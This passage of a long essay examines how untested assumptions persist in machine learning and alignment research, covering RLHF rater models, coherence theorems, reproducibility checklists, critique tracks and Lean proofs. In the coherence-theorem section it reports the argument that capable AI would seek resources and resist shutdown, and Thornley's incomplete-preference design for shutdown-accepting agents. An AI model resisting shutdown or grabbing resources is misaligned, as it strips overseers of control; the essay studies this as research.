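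The study measured belief in the claim about β amyloid, so it does not establish that the claim was false. One person classified the statements, and a colleague checked 17% of them. But other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 studies of an operation to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. Their authors cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned the operation received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced two claims about food and water in the same way, one of them through 2,926 documents.

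Machine learning assumptions differ from the β amyloid claim in that researchers can use them without believing them. Citing the Bradley-Terry model, for example, doesn't amount to claiming that it is true. The closer parallel is the loss of caveats, such as Christiano and colleagues' allowance for careless raters. Someone who cites their paper as the source of the formula is citing work that used partial return without testing it.

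Machine learning researchers sometimes come to treat a hypothesis as fact, much as happened with the β amyloid claim. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives the example of batch normalisation, a popular technique that speeds up training by rescaling the activations inside a network. The 2015 paper that introduced it said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those activations during training. The paper never specified how to measure such changes, so nobody could check the explanation. A later paper nevertheless described it as "well-known" that this shift makes deep networks hard to train, even though other research suggested that the explanation was wrong.

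The name caused further confusion because statisticians already used "covariate shift" for cases where the inputs change but the rule connecting them to labels does not. By 2018 a Google Scholar search for the term returned the batch normalisation paper first.

Batch normalisation improved training, so its users had little need to find out why it worked. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that this is common, and that authors with strong results feel free to offer unsupported explanations for them. They also blame the field's rapid growth, which left too few experienced reviewers, and a system in which reviewers see a paper only once, so a reviewer who rejects a flawed paper cannot be sure that the next conference will notice the flaw. They label these causes as speculation and include their own papers among the bad examples.

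There is some evidence that careful work in machine learning is cited more. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, found that reproducible papers in machine learning and medicine received more citations. The machine learning papers were mostly ones that Raff had found interesting, so they may not be typical. A 2021 study had concluded that papers in psychology, economics and the social sciences were cited more if their results failed to replicate. Raff found that this conclusion depended on unsuitable statistics, and that a better model showed no relationship in those fields.

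However, a result can be reproducible even if it rests on a false assumption. If researchers train an agent on simulated raters who add up rewards, another team can run the same code and get the same result, whether or not real people judge clips that way. Raff makes the related point that shared code passes on methodological flaws.

### Shared data sets

Researchers also reuse one another's data. Bernard Koch and colleagues reported in 2021 that machine learning communities were concentrating on fewer data sets, many of them borrowed from other tasks, and that a small number of elite institutions had produced much of the data the field used. When a community relies on a few data sets, it is hard for anyone to study what their creators chose not to record. For example, the standard preference data sets do not identify the rater.

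*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes how data can be used far from the context it came from. Researchers have used medical records from the Pima, a Native American people, thousands of times as a toy problem for testing classifiers. The historian Joanna Radin found that taking part in the research had not significantly reduced diabetes or obesity in the community. Data sets can also stay in use after they are withdrawn. One went offline in June 2019 after journalists and researchers raised privacy concerns, but copies and derivatives stayed available and kept appearing in publications.

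Concentration on a few datasets can also be useful. Because so many groups had used the same two test sets, Recht and colleagues could check a decade of progress in image recognition by building new versions of them.

### Theorems cited without their conditions

Alignment theory has a disputed example of a claim that spread by repetition. The claim is that an AI system will let others exploit it unless it maximises expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Many researchers concluded that a very capable system would act as if it maximised expected utility, since it would presumably avoid exploitation. They often added that such a system would probably seek resources and resist being shut down.

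The argument goes back to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a prominent version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which refers readers to a large family of "coherence theorems". Yudkowsky says the essay will not cover them all and admits to not knowing "even 5% of the variants".

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked what the theorems state. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't involve exploitation. Another, the complete class theorem, concerns strategies that are needlessly bad, but it applies only to agents that already satisfy two of the axioms. The Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences.

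Thornley's main target is the axiom of completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can violate this axiom even though it has to choose something. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

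The usual argument that gaps are dangerous is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. It works like this:

1. The agent owns the egg, and a trader offers the album in exchange. The agent has no preference, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it may accept again.
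3. The agent now has the same egg as before and one dollar less.

However, the agent does not have to accept both trades. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up the egg would then refuse to take it back at a loss and keep the album. If the agent knows in advance which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this rule never requires it to act against its preferences.

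Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that any summary of a theorem in plain English leaves out some of its conditions. He also pointed out that he and others had already questioned whether an advanced AI must have such preferences. By the end of their exchange, the two agreed on what the theorems state but not on whether researchers had made a serious error.

Shah is right that a summary need not list every condition, but completeness is part of what the argument was supposed to establish, so leaving it out makes the argument look much stronger than it is. Completeness was also the condition that most needed defending. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, a warning that, like others, did not carry over into machine learning research.

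Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, agrees that the argument fails as usually stated, but for a different reason. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave. The weak point is continuity, an axiom that rules out treating some outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten risk, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be odd, but each penny removes a risk, so nobody has exploited the agent. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) contains the most careful defence of the axioms, but according to Bales even it has no true money pump for continuity.

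Other critics, including John Wentworth and David Lorell, argued that agents with gaps in their preferences would still end up with needlessly bad results. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proved that such agents can avoid these results, using a rule similar to Thornley's. The proof covers agents that are uncertain about what will happen. Petersen also showed that there is a limit to how many gaps an agent following such a rule fills, even when it meets options it had never considered. This addresses the worry that the agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen lists a paper on the same subject as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

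Future AI systems may still have complete preferences, since training might produce them for other reasons. But Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that do not resist being shut down. Anyone who accepted the original argument had little reason to explore such a design, because the argument implied that capable agents would have complete preferences.

Some researchers now measure preferences instead of deriving them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits language models' preferences and computes utilities from them. Asking a model to pick one of two options isn't enough to test for gaps, since a model with a gap will still pick something. The researcher would also have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choices changed.

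The same axiom is built into most of the data used in RLHF. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that raters usually have to prefer one answer and may not call two answers incomparable. It traces this practice to how statisticians and machine learning researchers have long collected data, and concludes that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start". This conclusion is too strong without measurements of how often raters meet incomparable answers and how much forcing a choice distorts the result. Raters in the 2017 experiments could say they were unable to compare two clips, so researchers could offer that option again without inventing a new method.

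### When convenience is a good reason

One could object that this asks too much of assumptions. Milton Friedman gave the classic version of this defence in a 1953 essay on method in economics, arguing that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to predict, not by how realistic its assumptions are. An expert billiards player doesn't solve equations before each shot, but we can predict his shots well by assuming that he does.

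Several of the cases support Friedman. The Bradley-Terry model is false for related chatbots but still ranks them well. Ziebart and colleagues' model of taxi drivers predicted routes better than competing models, and people who only wanted to predict routes didn't need to know whether drivers really choose them as the model assumes.

But the defence works only if somebody has checked the predictions. Friedman discussed the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, which works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather. He thought it essential to specify where a formula works. His argument therefore does not justify an assumption that nobody has tested in its current use.

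The defence is also weaker when the goal is to learn what people want, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that better predictions of behaviour cannot determine what they want. Developers can get some evidence by checking whether people approve of the finished system, but a system trained on approval may have learned to get it in bad ways.

Sharing an assumption can also be useful in itself. Two groups that use the same model of the rater can compare their algorithms directly, as they could if they used the same test set.

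Checking everything would also slow research down. The 2012 AlexNet paper combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. But the experiments were expensive and the results were so good that waiting for the extra tests might not have been worthwhile. In economics, where journals demand more, a single paper can take years to appear. Lipton and Steinhardt accept these objections to their proposals but reply that many checks take only a few extra days.

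Replacements are not automatically better than the defaults they replace, either. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study by Melis and colleagues of networks that process text. Researchers had published a series of new designs with better reported results, but when Melis and colleagues tuned every network with equal care, a design hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Researchers had assumed, without testing it, that the new designs were responsible for the better results.

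### Lock-in or reasonable persistence

An assumption is locked in if researchers would be better off replacing it together but nobody gains by replacing it alone. Suppose a better model of raters would improve each group's results by 3 units, and adopting it would take work equivalent to 1 unit. If every group switched, each would gain 2 units. A group that switched alone would end up 2 units worse off, because it would also lose 4 units by no longer being able to use the shared benchmarks or compare its results with other people's. If adopting the model took 5 units of work instead, each group would lose 2 units even if they all switched, and keeping the old assumption would be sensible. Everyone keeps the old assumption in both cases, so we can't tell from its survival whether it is locked in or worth keeping.

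A better sign is whether anybody has measured what a replacement would gain in the same use. Bakshi and colleagues measured this for the Arena's leaderboard and found a tiny gain, so keeping Bradley-Terry scores there is reasonable. The gain is much less certain for reward models, so nobody can yet say whether developers are right to keep one score per answer.

Switching to AdamW was easy, and programmers took it up fairly quickly once Loshchilov and Hutter had explained the problem with weight decay. This suggests that researchers had kept the old penalty because they had not noticed the error, not because they preferred it. If a library offered a regret-based loss as a simple setting and researchers still used partial return, it would be unclear whether they had compared the two and found no difference or had never changed the default.

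The clearest sign that an assumption is locked in is a standard test that cannot show when an alternative is better. *B-Pref* is such a test for the partial return assumption, because its simulated raters add up rewards. A researcher who follows normal practice will find seemingly good evidence for keeping the assumption, because the test is built on it.

By these signs, partial return comes closest to being locked in. Most of the literature still uses it, although researchers have had evidence against it since 2022. Even here, its continued use may be partly reasonable, because it takes less computation than the regret model and often works when data are plentiful.

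The assumption of fixed values has lasted for a different reason. All eight rules that Carroll and colleagues examined have serious faults, so a developer who wanted to drop the assumption would not know what to replace it with.

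## Which research practices catch bad assumptions early

Researchers can test an assumption before they have a replacement for it, so that later users know where they can rely on it. But most established checks are meant to catch mistakes in how researchers carried out a study, such as a wrong number or code that doesn't run, so a paper can pass all of them and still rest on a false assumption.

### Checks that authors can run themselves

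In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, Biderman and Scheirer (2020) list ignored assumptions among the common faults in algorithm design. They point out that most applied machine learning projects get no outside review until the researchers submit a paper, when it is too late to change the design. Researchers therefore have to make the earliest checks themselves.

A team that plans to learn a reward from comparisons could start by asking a few people questions for which two models of the rater predict different answers. In the delivery van example, partial return predicts an even split, while regret predicts that 98% of people will prefer the clip in which the van drives towards the goal. If the team asks ten people, the chance that at least nine prefer that clip is about 1% under partial return and about 98% under regret.

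Real answers are less tidy. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues built, the two models' average losses differed by only 0.05 per answer. For the total difference to be three times its standard error, a team would need roughly

answers = 3² × (2 × 0.05) / 0.05² = 360

Here 2 × 0.05 approximates how much the difference varies from one answer to the next, if one of the models is nearly right. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If instead each person answers 40 questions and those answers have a correlation of 0.1, like the X-rays from one hospital, the team needs about 1,760 answers from 44 people. Knox and colleagues used 1,812 answers from 50 people. That is more than a quick poll would collect, but far fewer than the votes on Chatbot Arena.

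Authors can also rerun their main result under a rival assumption. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this changed the conclusion. Several papers, one of them in *Nature*, had suggested that AI models would degrade quickly if they trained on the output of earlier models. In those experiments, each new model trained only on the output of the one before it. When other researchers used a more realistic mixture of real and synthetic data, they found little or no degradation. The original papers could have included the same comparison. Some of the researchers who ran it also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so they are not neutral judges of the dispute.

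The rival assumption only has to be plausible. If the result holds under both assumptions, readers have less need to know which is right. In reward learning, a team can fit both models to the same human answers, so the extra work is mostly computing time. The hard part is thinking of a rival. In their 2017 footnote, Christiano and colleagues mentioned other ways of treating time within a clip, but Knox and colleagues did not publish the regret model until 2022.

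A third check is to generate test data from a different model than the one being fitted. This takes little work if a team already uses simulated raters, and it avoids the problem with *B-Pref*, whose raters all add up rewards, just as the fitted model assumes. But the result depends on which mismatch the team simulates. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann behaviour did great harm, whereas Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did little harm. A colleague could choose the simulated raters' rule and keep it secret, so that the team can't favour mismatches its method handles well.

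With hindsight, each of the seven assumptions can be matched with a check and a date when researchers could first have run it.

| Assumption | Check | Possible from |
|---|---|---|
| People choose in proportion to exponentiated reward | Add near-identical routes to a set and ask people to choose | 2007 |
| People add up a clip's rewards | Compare clips with equal rewards but different endings | 2017 |
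| One score explains every comparison | Have the same raters compare all three pairs among three clips or answers | 2017 |
| Data are i.i.d. | Test on data that another group collected | When two data sets first covered the same task |
| Values stay fixed | Simulate users whose values respond to the system | 2016 |
| Single neurons cannot be read | Have raters judge neurons and random directions without knowing which is which | 2022 |
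| Dividing by answer length is neutral | Rerun training without the division | 2024 |

Researchers could have run most of these checks as soon as they adopted the assumptions. But the table covers only assumptions that later attracted critics. A team in 2017 would have had many other assumptions to consider, and most of the checks might have found no problems. So these cases cannot show how much trouble such checks would save per hour spent.

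### A protocol for a reward-learning paper

The following steps combine checks that researchers used separately in the cases above.

1. Write out the assumed model of the rater in full. Include β, any allowance for careless answers, the treatment of ties, and the value of whatever happens after a clip ends. State whether the reward only has to rank options or whether the size of the differences matters too.
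2. Choose at least one rival model and find the questions on which the two models' predictions differ most.
3. Decide what result would count against the assumption. Then teach a small group of people a task with a known reward and ask them these questions. Let them answer "equally good" or "cannot compare", and record which answers came from the same person.
4. Fit both models to some of the people's answers and test them on the other people's. Splitting each person's answers between the two sets would be a form of data leakage.
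5. Simulate raters who follow each model, and learn from each set of answers with each model. Two models give four combinations, two of them mismatched.
6. Repeat the paper's main comparison under the rival model. If the conclusion changes, say so in the abstract.
7. Publish the answers with an anonymous identifier for each rater, and state which uses the checks covered.

The third step is harder for chatbots, because nobody can write down the true reward for a good answer and teach it to raters. A team could use an artificial task, such as judging answers by a fixed marking scheme, but people may judge differently when they use their own standards. The team could also check how well each model predicts new comparisons, which would be enough for a leaderboard but would not establish what people want.

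### Checklists

Conferences can require authors to answer questions about their methods. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, made a reproducibility checklist compulsory in 2019. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), 34% of reviewers who responded to a question about the checklist said authors' answers had helped them evaluate the paper. Papers with more "yes" answers also tended to be accepted more often. This may only mean that careful authors write better papers, but it gives all authors a reason to answer "yes".

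*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) explains that an early checklist for language-processing conferences only required authors to declare whether they had included the listed information, not to include it. Under the guidance for the current version, from ACL Rolling Review, authors should point out strong assumptions, such as independence, and say how robust their results are if those assumptions fail. Answering "no" is not grounds for rejection.

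In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 73,922 answers to the checklist from papers accepted at the 2025 EMNLP conference. They judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers to be poor or in bad faith because they were brief or empty, and found contradictory answers in 6% of the checklists. The 44.9% figure may be too high, since a brief explanation can be adequate. They also cite a study of 10,405 earlier submissions in which some authors had given the same answer to every question.

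Researchers can openly declare an assumption and still not test it. Biderman and Scheirer describe hundreds of papers that claim to determine people's gender from traits such as handwriting, walk or skin texture. Many of the researchers who wrote them acknowledged that these traits do not determine anyone's gender, and then ignored the problem.

A checklist could have helped preserve the caveats in the 2017 RLHF paper, because anyone who reused the formula would have had to restate them. It would not have caught the division by answer length, since authors cannot declare an assumption they haven't noticed. The AI assistant that NeurIPS tried out in 2024 had the same limit. According to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), its instructions were to look for discrepancies between an author's answers and the paper, so it could find a missing discussion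 of assumptions, but the instructions did not include checking whether the assumptions were true.

Guidance for reviewers can protect an entrenched assumption. Under the 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, reviewers should weigh a theory paper's assumptions against the novelty of its result and the "standard norms of the existing literature". This is fair to authors, who can't defend every assumption from scratch, but it also makes a paper easier to publish when its assumptions are already common.

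A more useful checklist question might be "Which study tested this assumption for this use?" Authors who could cite only papers that used the assumption without testing it would have to answer "none". The question would take a few minutes to answer, but authors could easily cite a study that doesn't support the claim, as authors writing about β amyloid did.

### Reproductions and refutations

In a reproducibility challenge, volunteers try to repeat published results. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that the NeurIPS 2019 challenge drew 173 reports, while the conference accepted 1,427 papers. They also describe Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, and the rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped.

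Attempts to reproduce a result often uncover missing details, but they can test an assumption only if they change something that the assumption treats as irrelevant. Recht and colleagues did this when they collected new test images for ImageNet. Rerunning the existing models on the original test images would have taught them nothing about the i.i.d. assumption.

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a quicker check, in which reviewers inspect an experiment's logs and recalculate the reported scores from saved outputs. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, recalculating took about five minutes with a short program and 45 to 60 minutes with a longer one. This would be a good way to catch wrong numbers, but it would have caught none of the seven assumptions.

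Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a broader remedy, a conference track for refutations and critiques. It would accept criticism of a paper's assumptions even if other researchers could reproduce the paper's results. They point out that reviewers have only a few weeks to examine a paper, and that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. Critics who find a flaw later have little incentive to publish it. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a poorly tuned competitor. He reported this on Twitter and nowhere else because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. A published critique of another, well-known paper received 2% as many citations as the paper itself.

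On the proposed track, reviewers would judge whether a critique was correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The original authors could take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it criticised.

One objection to a special track for critiques is that the main conference tracks already publish important ones. For example, a 2021 study won recognition for showing that many reported advances in deep reinforcement learning were not real improvements. But some of the papers it examined were six years old by then. A special track might also attract trivial complaints or incorrect critiques. One team that criticized a method for making image recognition more robust later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims.

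Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that peer-reviewed evidence on critiques is scarce and that they rely partly on anecdotes. Their examples make a good case that critics lack incentives, but cannot show that a new track would get assumptions tested sooner. Such a track might have helped most with Debreu's objection, because the experiment was easy but nobody had much reason to run it. It would have mattered less for the division by answer length, which Liu and colleagues found within about a year anyway.

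Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings, but the changes NeurIPS made for 2026 were narrower than the proposal. The conference made its existing reproducibility challenge an official track as an experiment. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* required authors to first have their work accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The papers remain part of the journal and do not enter the conference proceedings.

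The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers. Three of the people behind the refutations proposal wrote one of them, an award-winning critique of min-p, a method for choosing a chatbot's next word. Judging by their titles, none of the 16 tests a model of how people choose. Submissions also had to examine papers published since 2025, so a challenge to partial return would have to examine recent papers that use it, not the 2017 paper that introduced it to RLHF.

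NeurIPS also lets authors label a paper as a negative result. The guidelines are strict and require the result to contradict a popular belief, so a paper showing that a common assumption fails could qualify. The label probably excludes papers showing that an assumption is harmless, although these would be equally useful to people deciding whether to replace the assumption.

### Workshops and forums

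Critics can present unfinished work at workshops. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues presented their critique of fixed values at an ICML workshop on models of human feedback. This was a sensible place for a paper that identified a problem without a satisfactory solution. But the critique came eight years after the first assistance games, and a workshop gives developers no particular reason to change what they do.

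Alignment researchers also review one another's work on public forums and blogs, sometimes very quickly. Within about two months of Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, another researcher had tested part of its argument on 23 models. But the claim that coherence theorems rule out incomplete preferences circulated for years before Thornley checked it against the theorems in a 2023 essay.

Anyone can comment on a forum, with no deadline. Schaeffer and colleagues object that such debates can be decided by who has the most followers, exclude people who don't use the site, and leave no reliable record. These examples don't show how often forum review catches a bad assumption or wrongly discredits a good one.

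### Registered reports

Psychologists have tried registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's question and methods and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. So researchers can't improve their chances of publication by reporting only what worked.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports, a gap much too large to be due to chance. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce selective publication, false positive results, or both.

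However, the studies were not randomly assigned to the two formats. Researchers may choose registered reports to test riskier hypotheses or repeat doubtful findings, which would lower the share of positive results. An earlier comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz, covering all kinds of preregistered studies, found a smaller gap, 64% against 79%. A lower share of positive results also does not prove that the conclusions are more accurate. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) noted that there was relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended.

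The format's main advantage for machine learning is that reviewers could still change the design. In the dispute over neurons, they could settle the definitions before anyone saw the ratings. But the format would not help much if reviewers shared the researchers' assumption. Reviewers in 2017 would probably have approved a study that used partial return, because nobody had yet proposed the regret model.

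The delay could also be a problem in a field where a new model may appear before the reviewers reply. Many machine learning papers introduce a method instead of testing a hypothesis, so the psychology figures may not apply to them. A conference could test this by offering both formats and comparing similar studies.

### AI systems that look for errors

AI could make several of these checks take much less work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI system that searches published AI papers for mistakes. Researchers examined all 316 problems it reported in 60 randomly chosen papers and confirmed 263 (83%). Of those, they considered 86 substantive. In a separate test with 90 planted mistakes, the system found 60%.

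Even a fairly low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. At the same rate per paper, the system would raise about 24,000 false alarms at a conference with 27,000 submissions, and people would have to dismiss each one.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI review systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. Using several systems is therefore an easy way to find more errors, though it would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

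*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on machine learning and astrophysics papers. Three of the stronger systems caught between 57% and 73% of subtle planted errors, while those built on open-weight models caught less than 5% of even blatant errors. On astrophysics papers, the only system that always retrieved the cited papers found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. It did not have this advantage on machine learning papers. A system that reads the cited work might also notice when an author cites a paper as evidence for an assumption that the paper merely used.

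These tests involve errors that someone planted or that a reader could confirm. An entrenched assumption is more like an omission, because the test of it is missing. In Litvak's study, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, created by deleting information from the paper. This is a reason to doubt that a general search for errors would find untested assumptions, though a system might do better if asked to list them.

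This would be hard to measure fairly. A researcher could give a current model the 2017 RLHF paper and ask which assumption to test first, but the model's training data probably includes the criticism of partial return. A better benchmark would use assumptions that nobody has criticised yet and have researchers run the tests the model suggested, which none of these three studies does.

AI agents could also rerun papers under rival assumptions, if they can reproduce the original results. PaperBench tests whether agents can replicate machine learning papers from scratch. In early 2025 the top score was 21%. On a smaller set of the papers, people scored 41% and the same agent scored 27%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports these figures and found no later ones. Agents have improved greatly since early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what they can do now.

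*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) introduced 310 tasks in which an agent has to recreate a figure from a paper without seeing it. The paper cites recent work which found that leading agents were good at the engineering but struggled with many of the scientific parts of replication. Choosing a sensible rival assumption takes scientific judgement, but once a person has chosen one, an agent may only need to change a few lines of code and repeat the training.

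Agents seem particularly well suited to comparing code with published formulas. An agent could now check every popular library for errors such as the division by answer length. The paper that won the 2026 reproducibility track's top award used agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers.

### Formal proof

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical argument by computer. Authors have to state every condition that the proof uses, or the proof will not compile. This can reveal assumptions that human readers have filled in without noticing.

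In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and found errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton and colleagues proved by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

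Axiom's system also found a gap in a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a repost of a *Fortune* article, Aumann stated an assumption without proving it. The economist Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, called colleagues, who said that the gap made sense and that Aumann knew about it. Some experts may therefore have been relying on knowledge missing from the proof.

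Formal proof could help with the mathematics of RLHF too. One way to use a reward model is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. A 2020 OpenAI paper on summarisation gave a formula for how far this moves a chatbot from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

log n − (n − 1)/n

Other researchers built on this formula, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it gives only an upper bound. If a chatbot always gives the same answer, picking the best of four changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0, but the formula gives log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. The formula is exact only if the chatbot never gives the same answer twice, and Lean would not have accepted a proof without that condition. For long answers, which rarely repeat exactly, the error is probably small. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had rechecked the earlier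 results.

Someone still has to check that the Lean theorem means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also reports that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI mathematics papers released with Lean code do not state their main theorem in that code, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

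A correct Lean proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. Even if the Lean proof is valid, it doesn't establish that each step of the written proof is. Proof assistants can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed by Lean's developers, that made Lean accept a bogus proof.

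Of the seven assumptions, the division by answer length would have been the easiest to catch this way. A programmer who tried to prove that the code computed the PPO formula would have failed in the case where two answers have different lengths. A proof can't test the assumptions about people. Lean could confirm that unlimited comparisons reveal the best behaviour if raters judge clips by regret, but a researcher would still have to ask raters whether they judge clips that way.
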